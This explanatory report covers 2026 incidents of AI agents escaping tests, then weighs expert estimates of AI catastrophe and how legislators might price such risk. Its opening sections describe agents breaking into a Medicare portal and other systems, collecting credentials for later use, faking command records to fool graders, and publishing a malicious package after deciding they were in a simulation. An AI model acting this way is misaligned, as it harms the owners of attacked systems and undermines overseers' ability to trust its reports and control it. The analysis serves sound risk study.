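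In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in June when it gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurer. As far as the government's account shows, the agent was not taking part in a hacking test. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to 19 June. The government had not detected the access, and Albanese was angry that OpenAI did not report it until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

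OpenAI was slow to disclose another case. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

### From hacking to loss of control

These cases establish the first claim, that agents act outside their instructions, sometimes after writing that they shouldn't. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went well.

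The second claim depends on what counts as serious. The agents at OpenAI found and combined previously unknown security flaws, something that until recently took skilled human attackers. Claude mostly got in through weak passwords and similar lapses. One alert maintainer stopped the worst of what AISI saw. The capability is serious enough to harm a company, but none of these agents came close to disabling a country's power supply, let alone overcoming everyone who might try to stop them.

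The evidence that agents resist correction is weaker than some headlines imply. Nobody reported an agent that fought off an attempt to shut it down. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI cleared an earlier message board on 5 July while repairing the damage agents had done. Other agents had built a new one by 8 July, but they were looking for help with their tasks, not defending themselves against the staff.

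The agents did try hard to deceive their graders. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command or its result. These were all small trials, and the agents' reasoning mentioned automated scorers but never human reviewers. But OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. An agent that can falsify the evidence its overseers rely on is closer to resisting correction, even if it has only tried this on automated scorers.

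The evidence conflicts most on whether more capable systems behave worse. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer the company let them reason, and unauthorized probing increased during training. The incidents involving Anthropic's three models suggest the opposite. Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. The newest, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic cautions that the three situations differed and were not a controlled comparison. Even if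 newer models misbehave less often, they could cause more harm when they do, and companies run far more of them.

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Going from July's events to one would require an agent to keep itself running outside its developer's control, survive a determined effort to remove it, and then do something that killed or disempowered people on a vast scale. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

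The attack has one worrying link to the larger fear. Some of the agents at OpenAI stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. This resembles Stuart Russell's argument that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to seek the means of achieving it. His argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile, so it already covers the simpler explanation that a commenter on an essay about the attack suggested, that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task.

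How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on what she thought before. Suppose she had given each of the five claims a 50 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones were true. The chance of all five would have been about 3 percent. If the incidents convinced her of the first two, that figure would rise to 12.5 percent, with the other three claims still unproved. Someone who already expected agents to break into computers would have no reason to change her estimate.

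### Evidence that points the other way

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as "low". This is some evidence against alarm, especially since Anthropic gave the rating after finding its own break-ins. But Anthropic was rating a product it sells. A low rating also doesn't rule out occasional break-ins, and it applies only to this model.

The company also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. This bears on the fourth claim, because models that sped up AI research enough could improve faster than people learned to control them. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller speedup, such as 50 percent, which would still matter a good deal.

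A third piece of evidence concerns misuse rather than loss of control. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work of the kind involved in producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker. A model's written answers can look good enough to be dangerous without helping a novice do the laboratory work.

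But only nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, so it could have missed a sizable effect in either direction. It also didn't test what AI does for trained biologists, and developers have released much stronger models since. No one has run a comparable trial of the 2026 models.

### Two readings of the same events

These incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. The tests lacked the protections that apply to customers' use, some tasks were impossible and staff missed obvious warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes several of these warnings. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the message board, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI later calculated that its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack if it had been running. It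 also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they used ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic called its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", using "harness" to mean the software and settings around a model.

On this reading, the familiar remedies apply, so companies should properly seal and monitor their test environments, and victims should sue when they don't. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability and disclosure. One expert quoted by Scimex, a science news site, thought the "rogue AI" headlines obscured a story about economics, geopolitics and governance.

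The other reading is that these incidents are early, mild instances of the failure people feared. Misconfigured tests explain how the agents reached real systems, but not fully why they attacked them. AISI found that an agent sometimes went beyond its task even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. As early as 8 May, an OpenAI agent that couldn't open some links in a spreadsheet exercise tried to break into the software service to reach them. If developers reward results and can't fully specify the acceptable means, they should expect more of this from more capable agents with access to more important systems. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

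The incidents were probably not a stunt to show off powerful products, though a few commentators suspected one, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Hugging Face went public first, and OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for as long as it could.

The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest, because bad training made the agents likely to break out and bad containment let them. After the first two disclosures, lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concluded that these did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". They were writing about break-ins, so their remark does not extend to extinction.

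The ordinary-failure reading also has a weakness, because lawsuits and prosecutions can start only when someone knows that something happened. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, and neither had the Australian government.

### If AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper on how fast AI might advance. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), the paper cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. If that happened, developers could use AI to build better AI with much less human involvement. People might have too little time to find a fault like the one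 behind the July attack before a more capable model inherited it.

Senior people at two rival companies put their names to this alongside academics who have criticized the industry, but their agreement is not evidence that the extrapolation is right.

Skeptics answer that completing increasingly long tasks doesn't show that AI can do research. A months-long project requires choosing a worthwhile question and noticing when a result is wrong, and it may have to wait for experiments on scarce chips. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would add that institutions adopt technology slowly. The pace of research hasn't doubled, which supports the skeptics for now but can't refute a forecast about 2028. And slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if the danger starts inside a developer's own computers, as it did in July.

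### What would favor each reading

It would be much harder to explain the recent incidents as ordinary failures if agents in normal commercial use carried out a similar attack with every safeguard switched on. The same would be true if an agent hid its actions from human staff or copied itself elsewhere when they tried to shut it down, or if break-ins continued at companies that had fixed the faults they found in 2026.

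The opposite reading would be stronger if agents became far more capable over a long period while such incidents became rarer, and if outsiders could check the count. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence on its own, because many of these cases went unnoticed for weeks.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from waiting. They could give successive models solvable and unsolvable versions of the same challenge in a properly sealed copy of the internet, and record how often each model attacked a target outside its task. If newer models stopped and reported that a task was impossible, the fourth claim would look doubtful. It would look much stronger if they attacked more often, or behaved well only when their reasoning mentioned a test. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data. After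 the July attack, OpenAI restricted access to the model that had led it, and Wijk and colleagues were never able to question it.

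## Whether estimates of the chance of catastrophe can support a law

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so legislators have to rely on estimates of how likely one is. A person's *P(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and these estimates range from practically zero to near certainty. A 10 percent chance within a few decades would make AI one of the most urgent problems any government faces, but if the chance were one in a million, legislators could reasonably work on other problems instead.

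### What people were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the most elaborate forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and wars, spent months trying to change each other's minds. A later study compared people worried about AI with skeptics, and Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that their estimates differed by a factor of 250. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The newest panel figures, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

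| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Skeptics in the later study | Published 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI, which Lohn also calls extinction, by 2100 | 0.1% |
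| Worried participants in the later study | Published 2024 | The same | 25% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same | 10% (median) |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |

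The table's estimates, which range from 3 percent to 10, can't be compared directly because the groups were not all estimating the same event. People could survive permanent disempowerment, and up to nine-tenths of humanity could survive what the panel counted as a catastrophe.

Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less and another quarter gave 12 percent or more. The months of argument changed few minds. Press reports often omit one of the groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction as near 3 percent, which leaves out the superforecasters.

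### The "median of 10 percent"

The often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction was for years mostly a misreading. In October 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent across 1,321 answers. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

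The 10 percent figure came from elsewhere in the same survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. That is a share of respondents, not a median. One version did have a median of 10 percent, but it asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all of them together, yet its median was higher than the median for the broader question. Different researchers answered each version, so the groups' answers were inconsistent even though no individual contradicted himself.

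The claim became more accurate in September 2026, when AI Impacts published its survey from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10 percent for the general question and a mean of 18.3 percent. The median doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. If a few dozen of them had answered 5 percent instead, the pooled median would have been lower.

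The survey may not represent the field well. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. In 2023 her team checked whether some groups of researchers responded more than others, which is useful but can't show what those who didn't reply think about extinction. The survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

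### What executives and insiders say

Chief executives give looser figures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction. In 2024, Elon Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 or 20 percent. Neither gave a time frame or showed a calculation.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner. Hinton told the BBC that month that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five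 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative.

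### How much depends on the wording

The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes a test that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The organizers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

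AI researchers' estimates may be steadier than that, but they also vary with how the question is asked. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who chose to spend an evening at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The organizers had added a condition to the question that AI development continue "unimpeded".

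Published figures can also influence later ones. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10 percent. He warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts. The same surveys may also influence the people who read them, so agreement on 10 percent is weaker evidence than it looks.

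### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can't justify an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to a skeptic by counting past cases, deducing it from a theory or pointing to her own good judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. The choice of class is never perfectly clear, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

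Even a large reference class may not help much with an extreme event. titotal starts from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which death tolls followed a regular mathematical pattern, and extends that pattern to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes human extinction in the next 50 years. But the largest attack in the data is about seven orders of magnitude smaller than extinction, and a slight change in the pattern at larger death tolls would make the estimate a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

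A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size rises. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this method requires several shaky assumptions and doesn't address whether people would lose control.

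The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tournament's participants mostly explained their estimates with the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Their most technical argument is that a good record of forecasting other things, which might win over even a skeptic, can't show that a forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is reliable.

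### Could a track record expose a bad forecaster?

Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with one of two scores. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 80 percent scores about −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

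Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster who always states the true probability, and a cautious one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They find that the perfect forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion to have the same chance of the better Brier score.

So many forecasts are needed because the cautious forecaster's mistake lowers his score very little. On an event with a true chance of 0.1 percent, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is about 0.007 with the logarithmic score and 0.00008 with the Brier score. The thought experiment spreads true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. Averaged over all questions, the advantage shrinks to roughly 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single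 question by about 0.3, and halving its effect on the average takes four times as many forecasts. Making that effect smaller than the perfect forecaster's advantage takes about (0.3/0.000025)² forecasts with the logarithmic score, or more than a hundred million, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

The arithmetic is right, but the setup makes the problem look worse than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about fairly ordinary events. An examiner who suspected a forecaster of never giving a probability below 1 percent would ask only about rare events. If the forecaster said 1 percent every time and the true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, his forecasts would imply ten events in a thousand questions, but only about five would happen. If the true chances were one in a million, about 300 questions without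 a single event would be strong evidence that his forecasts were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such an error "empirically undetectable".

Their conclusion about AI still mostly holds after this correction. Telling a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk would still take about 30,000 questions. More importantly, someone who is good at predicting rare bank failures may have no special insight into superintelligence, which is again the problem of the missing reference class. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after it happened, either.

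The logarithmic score also penalizes mistakes unevenly, with an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes unsure forecasters toward the high end of their range. For example, a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 10 percent should report about 5 percent. That is the correct average of the two possibilities, so it isn't exactly a bias, but a legislator who sees only the 5 percent won't know that she thinks the danger may be almost nonexistent.

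### What defenders of forecasting reply

People who defend these forecasts answer that someone who refuses to give a number is still making an estimate. A senator who votes against a bill because the danger is "too speculative" has decided that the chance is too small to justify the bill, and nobody can check her reasoning unless she says what she thinks the chance is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that numbers confuse people, and cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. But their example also supports the defenders, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, no one would have learned how large a risk she had in mind.

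This reply is a good reason to state estimates openly, but it doesn't make them accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting but want forecasters to explain their methods. They support forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, where a forecaster can build a relevant record. Such forecasts would partly answer Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Events can refute a forecast about cyberattacks by 2031, while no single outcome short of extinction can refute a 10 percent forecast of extinction.

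Uncertainty also undermines confident low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but by their own argument the figures could equally be vast underestimates. Forecasters make errors in both directions. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes gives a 5 percent chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent. The forecaster Nate Silver made the opposite error when he gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. He assumed a 50 percent chance at each stage of the race and multiplied them together. His estimate was probably too low because a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Skeptics who multiply the probabilities of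 the steps to an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake.

Another reply is that some decisions need only a rough bound. A duty to report incidents costs little, so it might be worthwhile whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. But nobody has established a lower bound. As titotal points out, someone who can't remember the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion. Nothing comparable rules out a P(doom) of one in a billion. For stronger measures, existing estimates fall on both sides of the limits people propose. The 1 percent chance of catastrophe that OpenAI's witness in New York called unacceptable lies between the tournament's two medians for extinction, so a ban based on that limit would depend on which group Congress believed.

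The estimates are more helpful for the many laws that don't depend on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The superforecasters of 2022 gave much lower estimates of extinction than the tournament's AI experts did, but those on the 2026 panel think a smaller disaster is more likely than not. California's SB 53 deals with harm on roughly this scale, though it covers only certain causes. The reference-class problem is also less severe, because courts, insurers and accident investigators have seen many comparable events.

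These levels of harm are easy to confuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, more than $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to be catastrophic by 2030. IDM adds that many risk-management frameworks treat a risk that high as "intolerable" and would require action. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 1 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if AI advanced rapidly.

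### How much would a law change the risk?

Even with a perfectly accurate P(doom), Congress would not know how much a particular bill would reduce the danger. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers illustrated this with the example of an asteroid. If a large one were heading for Earth, governments would probably try to divert it. If everyone were sure they would succeed, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but governments would still need to divert the asteroid.

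Forecasts about AI have the same problem, because forecasters have to guess what governments will do. Some members of the 2026 panel gave lower estimates because they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. The median member gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A legislator who cited the panel's low estimates as a reason to pass nothing might be relying on forecasts that assumed governments would regulate AI.

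The panel's two scenarios come closer to what Congress needs. The panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid, and both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a law to slow AI would not necessarily cut the risk by eight points. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be hard, which would also make it less dangerous later. A law that slowed only American companies might have a much smaller effect, or none.

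### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks people ask experts the wrong question. Probability works well for randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, but less well for *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. He argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance.

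His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. She can describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. She knows that one side of the six has one, so her belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after she subtracts the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility is 4/6.
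- *Probability*, if she goes by the sides she has seen, is 1/3.

Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates probability as C/(C + N).

| Example | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
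| An expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts could both tell a Senate committee that the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, but differ in how much evidence they claim to have. The first claims to know the odds as well as a casino knows the odds at roulette. If she is right, more research won't change the number, and Congress should decide whether it can accept a one-in-four risk. The second has seen almost no evidence either way, and her 25 percent is a ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence. A single good study could change it completely. Her estimate supports laws that gather evidence, and perhaps precautions in the meantime, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

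Lohn applies the same method to the 250-fold gap between the worried group and the skeptics. Mathematically, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against it. The skeptics would reach 0.1 percent if they had strong evidence against catastrophe, with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the worried group would reach 25 percent if they had almost none, with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Lohn doesn't claim that this happened. The groups' beliefs probably differed too, because the worried participants were impressed by the way more intelligent species have wiped out others, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes usually come slowly.

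The method is mainly useful for distinguishing a lack of evidence for catastrophe from evidence against it, which a single percentage can't do. The calculations are much less reliable. The two experts in the table share a probability of 25 percent only because Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. A common alternative splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes and would give the nearly ignorant expert a probability of about 50 percent.

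Combining several experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each expert's estimate is treated as ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If the rest is treated as evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but many AI experts have read the same papers. Lohn suggests another method for experts who share evidence, and admits that having several methods with such different results is an important shortcoming.

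The comparison with a die has a deeper limit. A die is known to have six sides, but an expert filling in the ignorance figure for AI has to say what share of the relevant facts she doesn't know, when nobody knows how many there are. Plausibility can also be high for almost anything people understand poorly. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policy, but a danger's plausibility may be high only because no one has looked into it, so high plausibility alone is not enough to justify coercion.

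Legislators can still use his practical advice without doing the arithmetic. He wants them to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. A senator who heard Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent could ask how much of it rests on observed behavior, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and how much on argument. She could also ask what he counts as evidence against a catastrophe, and how far his estimate would fall if her bill passed.

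## How governments and courts weigh a disaster nobody can measure

A senator who asks an expert how much her bill would reduce the chance of catastrophe will probably hear that nobody knows, and she will still have to vote. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several rules for such a choice. She could compare expected costs with expected benefits, take precautions without waiting for proof, or choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These rules can lead to different votes on the same bill. Under American law, Congress is largely free to choose among them, but federal agencies have much less freedom.

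### Pricing a very small chance

To compare expected costs and benefits, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied this method to human extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004). One of his examples was a particle accelerator on Long Island that a few people feared might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. He put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, and assumed an annual chance of 1 in 10 million. That gave an expected cost of $60 million a year to weigh against the value of the accelerator's research.

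Federal agencies price deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A law that cut the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $34 billion, and one that cut it by 1 in 10 million, $340 million.

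Ten million dollars is now a low value for a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Using that value raises the two benefits to about $48 billion and $483 million. Neither calculation counts foreigners or future generations.

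The dollar value placed on a life matters much less than the law's effect on the risk. Suppose a safety law would cost $5 billion and each life is valued at $10 million. The law would bring a net gain of $29 billion if it reduced the risk by 1 in 100,000, but a net loss of nearly $4.7 billion if it reduced the risk by 1 in 10 million. No forecaster can tell these two effects apart. The 2022 tournament's two median forecasts for extinction differ by more than 2,600 times the larger reduction. The law might also raise the risk, which would make its benefit negative.

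Posner partly got around this by doing the calculation backward. Dividing the $5 billion cost by $3.4 quadrillion shows that the law would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 680,000. The senator can then ask whether she believes the law would do at least that much. She still has to judge that herself, but it is easier than estimating the risk, and a colleague who calls the law a waste of money has to say how small he thinks its effect would be.

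### Pascal's wager and the people alive now

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that some arguments about extinction work the same way. If extinction is unimaginably bad because it would prevent all future lives, then reducing its probability always comes first, however weak the evidence. They add that even if we count only the billions of people alive now, a 1 percent risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They think it would be "incredibly unwise" to take such measures based on a number nobody can support.

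Some people who worry about extinction accept the first half of this objection. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future generations "overshoots". It could commit a government to cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from everyone else. Voters would not put up with that, so a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument. They say it doesn't need to, because the lives of people alive today already justify spending much more than governments do now.

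Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and propose a ten-year prevention program that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. If the program cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

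The calculation uses cautious prices, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley imagine many possible worlds that all fit the present evidence, and find it plausible that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the program would cost more than it was worth.

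Most of the spending in the calculation is also for biological defenses, which would take about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The biological spending is defensible without any forecast of extinction, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century and cost trillions. There is no such record for AI. Still, the AI portion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a decent argument for funding research, but not for a ban, which would cost far more.

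In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the risk from AI alone. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of a period. In the baseline case, the period is ten years and the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending has diminishing returns and can remove at most half of the risk; spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

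On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent. He concedes that nobody thinks the country chose that amount well. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

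| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
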